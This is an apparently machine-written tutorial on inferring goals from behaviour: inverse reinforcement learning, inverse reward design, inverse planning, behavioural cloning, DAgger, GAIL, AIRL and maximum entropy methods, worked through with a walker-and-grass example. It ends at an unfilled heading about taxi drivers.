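# Inferring reward functions and goals from behaviour: inverse reward design, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning

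## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design and inverse planning are methods from artificial intelligence and cognitive science for inferring what a person wanted from what they did or wrote. Each is named after the forward problem it reverses. In reinforcement learning, for instance, an engineer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each situation with a number, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the mapping by inferring a reward function from behaviour.

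The forward problem starts from a reward function, but often nobody has one. Chess is easy to score as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is hard to score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes the table and egg examples from Christiano and colleagues. Many people can scramble an egg, though, and most can say roughly what matters in doing it. Inverse methods use such behaviour and descriptions as evidence about the reward function.

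### A walker, some grass and a dirt path

A walker is heading for a gate. The straight route takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, and the way round takes 6 steps, all on dirt. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each step on grass carries an extra penalty of either 0.5 or 2. An observer watching the walk does not know which.

The usual model for such a case is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives its standard parts. A state is a situation the walker can be in, here the cell it occupies. An action is something the walker can do there, such as step north. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action. On this map, every step takes the walker to the cell it chose, so each probability is 0 or 1. The reward is the number attached to each state or step,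 and costs are negative rewards. Many MDPs also have a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, but a six-step walk doesn't need one.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "world model" for a Markov decision process without its reward function. The observer of the walker has such a model and knows the full map, but not the reward value of the grass.

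A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states the walker never reaches. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The observer usually sees trajectories and has to infer the policy from them.

To limit what must be inferred, most work describes a trajectory by a few measured properties, called features, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. Here the features are the number of steps and the number of grass cells. The weight on steps is fixed at −1, so only the weight on grass, which is either −0.5 or −2, must be inferred.

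| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Total reward if grass costs 0.5 | Total reward if grass costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4 | 2 | −5 | −8 |
| Dirt | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

A walker who never errs takes the grass when the penalty is 0.5 and the dirt when it is 2, so one walk would be enough to tell which penalty applies. Real walkers get distracted, misjudge distances and act for reasons that a map doesn't show, so the observer has to reason with probabilities.

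### Bayes' rule and Boltzmann rationality

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. Take how probable the hypothesis was beforehand (the prior), multiply by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescale so that the answers for all the hypotheses add up to 1. The result is the posterior. With w for the weights and D for the evidence:

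P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

The likelihood requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. For a choice among whole trajectories, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in this form:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β × R(ξ′))

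Here ξ is the trajectory the walker took, R(ξ) is its total reward under the weights w, and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the walker could have taken. The number β (beta) sets how closely behaviour follows reward.

Suppose β is 1 and the walker goes around the grass on dirt. If the grass penalty is 2, dirt is the better route by 2 units and the formula gives it a probability of 0.88. If the penalty is 0.5, dirt is the worse route by 1 unit and its probability is 0.27. An observer who began with even odds on the two penalties now puts the probability of the higher one at 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. A second dirt walk, independent of the first, raises that to 91%. An observer who began with a probability of 10% for the higher penalty would reach only 27% after the first walk.

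A walk across the grass would have moved the observer who started at even odds further, to an 86% probability that the penalty is low. Crossing the grass when the penalty is 2 loses 2 units, while going round when it is 0.5 loses only 1, and the formula makes large mistakes less likely than small ones.

The answer also depends on β. At β = 0 the walker picks at random, so the dirt walk doesn't change the odds. At β = 0.1 the posterior probability of the high penalty is 54%, and at β = 5 it is above 99%. Jeon and colleagues point out that as β grows without limit, the choice becomes a constraint that the reward of the chosen option must be at least as high as that of every alternative. For the dirt walk, this means the grass penalty is at least 1, which is enough to choose between 0.5 and 2 but would not distinguish 2 from 20.

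In tasks with many decisions, the formula is often applied to one action at a time. The total reward is then replaced by the action's Q-value, which is the expected reward from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Both versions agree on the walker's map because it has only one fork.

Why an exponential? There are at least two derivations, and they disagree about what the noise is. Jeon and colleagues start from a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best, and they assume nothing further about that person. The Boltzmann formula follows, with a wider margin giving a lower β. The economists' derivation, which Rawat and Rust set out, has a person who always takes the best option, but whose reward includes a part that the observer cannot see. If that hidden part follows a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the choices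 look random from outside and their probabilities take the same form. Economists know it as the multinomial logit and machine learning researchers as the softmax. (Rawat and Rust write σ for the scale of the noise, which is 1/β, and keep the letter β for the discount factor.)

If a walker goes round on dirt when the penalty for crossing grass is only 0.5, one account treats the detour as a mistake and the other as a choice made for a good reason, perhaps thin shoes. The arithmetic doesn't show which account is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the walker, since they would want to correct a mistake but respect a private reason.

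The sum in the formula also depends on an assumption about which routes the walker could have chosen. If the walker has never noticed the way across the grass, dirt is the only option, so its probability is 1 whatever the penalty, and the walk gives no evidence about the penalty. An observer who wrongly counts the grass route as an option will still report 77%. Jeon and colleagues identify this risk in any choice whose alternatives nobody lists.

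### Three inference problems

The same two formulas work for different kinds of evidence, if the observer can treat the evidence as a choice. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues also treat a written reward function as a choice among all the reward functions the designer could have written, where each stands for the behaviour it would produce. They do the same for switching a robot off, where the alternative was to leave it running, and for a row of shoes by a door, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

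| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Inverse reward design | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer has | Recorded trajectories, sometimes a whole policy | A written reward function, and the world its designer had in mind | One agent's actions in one episode, often unfinished |
| What is unknown | The demonstrator's reward function | The reward function the designer intended | The agent's goal, sometimes its beliefs |
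| What the observer assumes | The world model, usually the features, and a behavioural model | The world model, the rewards the designer could have written, how a robot would act on each, and how well the designer chooses | The world model, the possible goals, the costs of actions, and a behavioural model |
| What the answer is for | Training a machine, or predicting what people will do when conditions change | Acting sensibly in a world the designer did not foresee | Explaining the agent's actions, predicting the next ones, or helping |

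Inferring the walker's grass penalty is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the observer starts with a set of trajectories and an MDP without its reward function, and looks for the reward function that best explains the trajectories. In one early application, engineers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Economists more often want to know what people would do under rules that do not yet exist. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data alone to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed the outcomes under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and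 a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

Demonstration can be a slow way to communicate a goal. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in a sentence, whereas showing it takes several mornings. Inverse reward design starts from an explicit statement in the form of a reward function. Suppose a designer is building a robot for the walker's map and writes down −1 per step and −2 per grass cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the proxy reward, and the one the designer meant the true reward. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the world they have in mind. The −2 is then fair evidence that the robot should go round the grass on this map. It is much weaker evidence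 for the exact figure, since a penalty of 3 would send the robot the same way. It is no evidence about lava, which the map does not contain.

In an inverse planning version of the example, a bench stands halfway along the dirt path, three steps from the start and three from the gate. The observer knows that the grass penalty is 0.5 and has to infer whether the walker is going to the bench or the gate. The walker turns on to the dirt. Someone bound for the gate would do this with probability 0.27. Someone bound for the bench almost certainly would, because crossing the grass and doubling back from the gate costs 8 instead of 3. If both destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the walker is going to the bench is now 79%. With a known penalty of 2, walkers bound for the gate usually take the dirt as well, and the probability is only 53%. An observer who knows neither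 the penalty nor the destination cannot tell how much each explains the turn, so inverse planning usually takes the costs as given.

### Where the problems came from

Economists were inferring preferences from choices before inverse reinforcement learning existed. McFadden did so from single choices in 1973, and in 1987 Rust extended the work to sequences of choices made under uncertainty. Rawat and Rust treat this research and inverse reinforcement learning as two approaches to the same problem, developed separately but leading to similar mathematics.

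In machine learning the problem dates from a conference abstract, Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. According to Arora and Doshi, one use Russell intended was modelling human and animal behaviour, which is hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three methods for solving the problem, two that need the whole policy and one that works from a finite set of trajectories. They also characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes all policies equally good.

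Inverse planning came from psychology, as an account of how people understand each other's actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people infer intentions from actions by inverting a model of planning, by analogy with the saying that vision is inverse graphics, the recovery of a scene from an image. They thought inverse reinforcement learning came close to this but put too few constraints on the reward, because the goals people attribute to one another have more structure, such as reaching an object, or reaching it by way of a certain spot. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed the idea and tested it against people's judgements of moving figures in mazes.

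Singh and colleagues formalised the reward design problem in 2010 as choosing a reward function for an agent, given what the designer really wants. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which assumes that a fallible designer has approximately solved this problem and infers what the designer wanted from the chosen reward function.

Some people use "inverse reward design" for any recovery of a reward, including from trajectories, although the evidence in the 2017 paper is a written reward. The sections that follow cover both problems, and always use "inverse reinforcement learning" for recovering a reward from trajectories. The distinction between inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning is less clear, and Baker and colleagues offered the two terms in 2009 as alternative descriptions of how people understand actions. Here, inverse planning means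 inferring one agent's goal in one episode.

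## Deciding whether to copy behaviour or infer its reward

Imitation learning trains a machine to do what a skilled person did, without inferring a reward function. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, needs only recordings of the person's behaviour. Inferring a reward also requires a world model or an environment to practise in, an assumption about how the person chooses, and usually far more computation.

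### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Cloning treats demonstrations as labelled examples for ordinary supervised learning. The engineer cuts each trajectory into pairs, a state and the action the demonstrator took there, and picks a policy class, which is the set of policies that training can produce (all the settings of one neural network, say). Training then searches the class for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. A common measure of fit is the log loss:

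Σ log( 1 / π(a | s) )

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the recorded action. A policy that gave every recorded action a probability of 1 would score 0. After training, the machine reads the current state, takes the action the policy predicts, and repeats this in the next state.

Copying behaviour does not require knowing why the demonstrator acted. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the demonstrator to follow any policy, good or bad.

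A cloned policy's mistakes can compound because a wrong action changes the state it faces next, whereas mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph a classifier gets next. If every recorded walk stayed on the dirt path and the cloned walker steps on to the grass, no recorded pair covers that cell. The next action is therefore a guess, and a bad guess takes the walker to cells even further from the recordings.

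Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can make the damage grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a policy when each step costs between 0 and 1, π* is the demonstrator's policy, and T is the horizon, or number of steps. The error rate ε is how often the clone picks a wrong action in the states the demonstrator visits. The chance that an error takes the clone away from those states within T steps is at most Tε. Each of up to T steps can then cost 1, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone's expected cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to 10 on a 100-step task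 and by up to 1,000 on a 1,000-step task, which is the largest difference possible. Extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon on some tasks, so a better proof could not remove the square for this way of training.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), keeps the demonstrator involved. The machine first trains on the recordings and then runs its own policy. The demonstrator labels each state it reached with the right action, and the machine retrains on the old and new pairs together. Repeating this cycle adds the states that the machine's own mistakes lead to. A policy that errs at rate ε in its own states incurs at most uTε more loss than the demonstrator, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road u is small, because a good driver can steer back, but beside a cliff it may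 be close to T, which brings the bound back to about T²ε. Roboticists still use DAgger, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. It requires a demonstrator who will label states on demand.

### How far later theory narrows the gap

For more than a decade, the usual view was that error grows in proportion to T² for behaviour cloning and T for interactive methods. Foster and colleagues showed that much of this difference came from how people trained and analysed the cloned policies. In the table, n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and c is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. The bounds leave out constant factors.

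| Method | Shortfall against the demonstrator | With T = 100, R = 100, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning that counts wrong actions | R × T × c / n | 10,000 × c / n |
| DAgger | u × T × c / n | 100 × c / n |
| Cloning with the log loss | R × c / n | 100 × c / n |

Their proof replaces the error rate per step with the chance that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once in an episode. Until they first disagree, both are in the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and moving from the demonstrator's states to the clone's adds no penalty. Disagreeing lowers the episode's total reward by at most R. Minimising the log loss fits the probabilities of whole trajectories, which keeps the chance of any disagreement to about c / n. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clone worse.

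The result holds only if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. The policy must also share its parameters across time steps, because otherwise c grows with T, and the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same state. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of n. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning across all policy classes.

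Real projects often break the first condition, for instance when a demonstrator acts on memory and the learner sees only the present moment. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that errors can then compound again. Even if the class contains a good approximation to the demonstrator, training that scores one step at a time can produce a policy whose error is larger than that approximation's by a factor that grows with T. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments where the learner sees only part of the state. The performance of cloning depended strongly on the horizon, and that of DAgger depended on it less.

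Continuous actions, such as steering angles, cause a different problem. A predicted angle is never exactly right, so the chance of some disagreement in an episode is always 1 and the proof gives no useful guarantee. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control systems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even though the systems are stable and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic. Inferring a reward does not help if the learner has only the recordings and can't practise. More varied demonstrations do help, as does predicting several actions at once and carrying them out as a block. These systems are worst cases, though. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, and its clone still performed well.

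Interaction can also help when the budget is measured in labelled states instead of whole trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024) proved in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that asking the demonstrator about well-chosen states beats cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from and the answers don't cost too much more than recorded data. On several of their four simulated robot tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

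Compounding errors are therefore a weaker argument for inferring rewards than they once seemed, because a better loss, more varied data or a patient demonstrator can each reduce them without a reward function.

### A longer detour

The stronger argument for inferring the reward concerns changes in the environment. On the original map, a walker with a grass weight of −2 takes the dirt route because its total reward is −6, compared with −8 for crossing the grass. A fallen tree then lengthens the dirt route from 6 steps to 9.

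A clone trained on the old walks has learned to turn on to the dirt at the fork. The fork looks the same on the new map, so the clone turns there again and scores −9. A learner that has inferred the weight of −2 adds up the rewards along both routes and crosses the grass for −8, as the original walker would.

The reward learner did not need the exact weight. Both candidates from the previous section, −0.5 and −2, now favour crossing, so an observer unsure which was right would still act correctly. An observer who knew only that the penalty was at least 1 could not decide, because any penalty above 2.5 still makes the dirt route better. The clone could also have acted correctly if its recordings had included detours of many lengths and its input had included the length.

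### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from the field's assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But it shows that a learner can perform as well as the demonstrator without finding the right reward.

They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's feature expectations, written μ, are the average totals of each feature over an episode, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected reward is then w · μ, each weight times its feature's average total, added up. If the learner's averages are within ε of the demonstrator's μ_E, then for any weights w of length at most 1:

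| w · μ − w · μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The inequality holds for every such set of weights, so it holds for the true ones, whatever they are.

A walker on the original map who crosses the grass on half of all walks averages 5 steps and 1 grass cell per walk. A learner that tosses a coin at the fork has the same averages, so it matches the walker's score without needing to know the grass penalty. Both score −5.5 if the penalty is 0.5, −7 if it is 2 and −25 if it is 20.

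To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats a guess at the reward:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

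Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning, but its weights are used only to find where the learner still falls short. At the end, a person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the averages within ε of the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and that a learner with k features needs at most about this many demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator, with a chance of failure no greater than δ:

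m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

Here γ is the discount factor. The formula does not include the number of states, so a world with many states but few features needs few demonstrations. If the features miss part of the true reward, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the missing part.

The first test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions carried rewards, and moves failed 30% of the time. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few expert trajectories. A policy that simply repeated the expert's action in cells it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. In the second test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions and one that sought them. The program reproduced all five recognisably. For the style that sought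 collisions, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned driving. The learned weight on collisions was +0.234 for that style and −0.077 for the one that avoided them. Those signs make sense, but the theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the demonstrations were made. A walker who always took the old dirt path averaged 6 steps and no grass. If the only way to avoid the grass is now a 9-step detour, no policy can match both averages, and the closest match is to cross the grass on about half of all walks. Whatever the penalty for grass, always taking the better route is at least as good as that mixture.

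### GAIL and AIRL

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner that only needs to act like the demonstrator should learn a reward at all. They proved that inferring a reward by the maximum entropy method, which the next section explains, and then running reinforcement learning on it produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so it describes behaviour much more fully than the averages of a few features do. Their method, GAIL, aims to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure directly.

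GAIL trains two networks, a policy and a classifier called the discriminator, against each other. The machine runs its current policy, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the machine's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. A small reinforcement learning step then moves the policy towards pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The two steps alternate until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the machine's pairs from the demonstrator's.

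Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, teaching a humanoid body to walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching with a robot arm. GAIL also needed a lot of practice during training, about as much as learning the task from the true reward.

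GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward function. Its discriminator scores every state and action during training, as a reward function would. However, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that a discriminator at its optimum outputs 0.5 for everything, so it does not rank any state or action above another.

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end:

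D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The formula includes the current policy's probability for the action, so everything else that training learns has to go into the function f. When D reaches 0.5 everywhere, exp(f) equals the demonstrator's probability for each action. But f then measures the action's advantage, meaning how it compares with what the demonstrator would otherwise do, and that depends on the old world. On the walker's map, such a reward might subtract 2 for turning on to the grass and nothing for any other move. It gives the right choice on the old map, but with the 9-step detour a walker following it still goes round, as the clone does.

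AIRL's remedy is to split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, depends only on the current state s. The second compares s with the next state s′ and takes up what Fu and colleagues call shaping, rewards for progress that leave the best policy unchanged in the training world but can mislead in another. If the true reward depends only on the state, each action has one certain result and the states are sufficiently connected, g equals the true reward plus a constant. (The constant is harmless when all episodes last equally long. On the walker's map it would change the price of a longer route.)

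Fu and colleagues tested this by changing the environment after training. In one test, they moved the opening in a wall from one side of the maze to the other. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other methods kept taking the old route, which was now blocked. The researchers also trained a four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward crawled forward on the hind legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, reused without retraining, scored −59.

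So AIRL can produce a reusable reward, though here it reached well under half the score possible with the true reward. The state-only restriction can also lower scores in the original environment. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. When nothing changed between training and use, unrestricted AIRL and GAIL did about equally well.

### Choosing between them

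The best reason to infer a reward is that the environment will probably change. An inferred reward adds little for a warehouse robot that will repeat recorded routes among the same shelves. If the shelves will move, the robot's developers must either record new demonstrations for each layout or infer the reward behind the old ones. A later section covers how far an inferred reward can be trusted in a new environment.

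Another reason to infer a reward is the hope of outperforming the demonstrator. *SPLASH!* (2025) gives the usual argument, that a reward capturing what a demonstrator was trying to do can yield an optimal policy from imperfect demonstrations. Suppose a walker with a grass penalty of 2 takes the 6-step dirt route on 88% of walks and crosses the grass on the rest, for an average return of −6.24. A clone that reproduces those proportions also averages −6.24. A learner that treats the crossings as mistakes can infer the penalty and take the dirt route every time, for a return of −6. A clone that always took the most common action would do as well here. Inferring the reward is more useful when the demonstrator chooses well in easy cases and badly in hard ones, because a planner can apply the preferences shown in the easy cases to the hard ones. The learner also has to be right about which choices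 were mistakes. If the walker crossed the grass on days when time was short, a policy that always takes the dirt route would make the walker late on those days.

People can inspect an explicit reward. Abbeel and Ng's weights for the aggressive driver show that the reward favours collisions, whereas with a cloned policy people would have to see it hit a car to find this out. Inspection works best when the reward is a short list of named features. A reward stored in a neural network is much harder to read, and weights that produce the right behaviour may still be wrong.

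Which approach needs less data depends partly on whether the behaviour or the reason for it is simpler. In the bounds from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the number of demonstrations needed depends on the variety of policies under consideration for cloning, and on the variety of rewards for adversarial methods. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, 64 weights explained behaviour in 16,384 cells, which favoured inferring the reward. A simpler reward doesn't guarantee an advantage, because for a consistent demonstrator the same bounds grow as 1/ε for cloning and 1/ε² for the adversarial method, where ε is the permitted error. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the adversarial rate to 1/ε for both demonstrations and practice episodes, but their modified objective penalises large rewards and departures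 from a reference policy, so the rate is not directly comparable with cloning's. They also observe that cloning's success rules out any general claim that a learner must interact with the world.

Behavioural cloning, however, needs no planning or practice during training. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a full reinforcement learning problem for every guess at the reward weights, and GAIL and AIRL need practice in the environment throughout training. That practice is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a public road or a hospital ward.

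Cloning's other advantage is that it needs no theory of what the demonstrator wants. The engineer doesn't have to list the features that matter, decide how rational people are or separate mistakes from choices made for private reasons. If the walker avoids the grass because of thin shoes, the clone avoids it too, even if the engineer never considered shoes. A reward learner with the wrong features or the wrong model of error can infer from the same walks, with high confidence, preferences the walker never had. Copying is usually the better choice when the machine will work in the demonstrator's own conditions and the demonstrator is good enough. A cloned policy is also a reasonable starting point for the other methods. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from one to reduce the practice it needs.

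## Inferring a reward from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes five steps:

1. Fix the world model. The observer lists the states and actions, works out where each action leads, and decides what ends an episode.
2. Choose the features. The fitted reward can express preferences about these and nothing else, so a walker who avoids mud will look erratic to an observer who counts only steps and grass.
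3. Choose a behavioural model, which sets how far behaviour may fall short of the best.
4. Fit the reward. A program searches for the weights that make the recorded behaviour optimal or most probable, or it works out a probability for every candidate.
5. Check the answer. The observer plans with the fitted reward and compares the plan with behaviour that the program did not see during fitting.

Three early methods differ mainly in steps 3 and 4. Ng and Russell's method assumes the demonstrator never errs. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning allows for errors and returns a single set of weights. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also allows for errors, but returns a probability for every candidate reward.

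### Ng and Russell's inequalities

The simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrator's whole policy is known and optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy does no better than following the policy throughout. Each pair of a state and an alternative action therefore gives one inequality.

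Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive these inequalities in matrix form. Let R be the list of rewards for all the states, P* the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, and P_a the same table for some other action a. The value V of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

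V = R + γP\*V, and therefore V = (I − γP\*)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator's action must lead to states that are worth at least as much, on average, as the states action a leads to, so P\*V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V leaves a condition on the reward alone:

(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

A reward makes the policy optimal if and only if it satisfies these inequalities. The observer knows everything in them except R.

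If the grass penalty on the walker's map is g, the dirt route from the fork is worth −6 and the grass route −4 − 2g, so taking the dirt route is optimal only if g is at least 1. A whole policy also specifies actions in cells the walker never enters. Suppose the first step of the straight route lands on grass, and a walker placed there would continue to the gate rather than step back and go round. Continuing is worth −3 − g and going back −7, so g is at most 4, an upper limit that recordings of dirt walks could never provide.

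Many rewards usually satisfy all the inequalities, including any reward that is the same everywhere, for reasons that a later section covers. Ng and Russell choose among them by margin and simplicity:

maximise Σ (value of the demonstrator's action − value of the next best action) − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over all the states. The first favours rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly right. The second, weighted by a number λ that the observer picks, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The inequalities still have to hold, and no reward may exceed a fixed bound, because otherwise scaling up all the rewards could widen every margin without limit. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly.

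The margin at the walker's fork is 2g − 2. If we consider only that fork, keep the step weight at −1, and assume that the two cells on the straight route are the only grass on the map, raising g by 1 adds 2 to the first sum and 2λ to the amount subtracted. Any λ below 1 therefore pushes g up to the bound, and any λ above 1 pushes it down to 1. The observer's settings determine the penalty, since the walks only rule out values below 1. Zhu and colleagues note that when all the rewards are free to vary, the bound affects only their overall scale. But λ still matters, because above a certain value the best answer is zero reward everywhere. They recommend setting λ just below that value, which gives the simplest nonzero reward.

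In their test, the program received the optimal policy for a 16 by 16 grid where 10% of moves went in a random direction. It found a reward in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between this reward and the true one was 0.85, where a random reward would score about 0. The best policy for the inferred reward chose the right action in 94% of cells.

The method works less well on people. When someone pursues one goal and then another, the zero reward may be the only one that satisfies all the inequalities. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the recording at each change of goal and fit a reward to each piece. The version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires the demonstrator's action to beat each alternative by a margin of 1, but allows shortfalls with a penalty.

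Observers also rarely have a whole policy. When only recorded trajectories are available, Ng and Russell proposed alternating between guessing the reward weights and finding the best policy for them, much as Abbeel and Ng's imitation algorithm later did. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains this procedure.

### Maximum entropy

Suppose a walker takes the dirt on three walks and crosses the grass on a fourth. Both choices can be optimal only if the two routes have equal value, so Ng and Russell's inequalities would give a penalty of 1, even though the walker favours the dirt by three to one.

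Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not require the behaviour to be optimal. They look for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average feature counts equal those in the recordings, which here are 5.5 steps and 0.5 grass cells per walk. With two routes only one distribution fits. With thousands of routes a great many do, and some of them favour particular routes for no reason that the recordings support. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches the averages. It has this form:

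P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f_ζ) / Z(w)

Here f_ζ is the list of feature counts for the trajectory ζ, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories. This is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, and any other β would only rescale the weights. Unlike the two derivations in the first section, this one starts from what an observer is entitled to assume and requires no theory of how people choose.

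Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is:

∇L(w) = observed feature counts − feature counts expected under w

For the four walks, the weight on steps stays at −1 and the weight on grass starts at −0.5. The formula then gives the grass route a probability of 0.73, so the expected number of grass cells per walk is 1.46. The average in the recordings is 0.5. Adding the difference of −0.96 to the grass weight brings it to −1.46. At that weight the expected number is 0.57, so the next change is much smaller and brings the weight to −1.53. The weight settles at −1.55, where the grass route has a probability of one in four.

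If each action always has the same result, as on this map, the likelihood has no false peaks, so the starting weight doesn't matter. But it may have no peak at all. For a walker who took the dirt every time, the observed count of 0 is always below the expected count, so the weight keeps falling without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this, and Ziebart and colleagues' optimiser has a similar effect.

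The expected counts take the most computation, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by making two passes over the map. The backward pass starts at the destination and works outwards, giving each state a total for all the routes from it to the destination. An action's probability is its share of its state's total. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate how often the demonstrator would visit each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its features gives the expected counts.

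When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method relies on an approximation that holds only if chance has little influence on behaviour. Ziebart later developed maximum causal entropy, a version for demonstrators who cannot know in advance how chance events will turn out.

### Predicting the routes of taxi drivers

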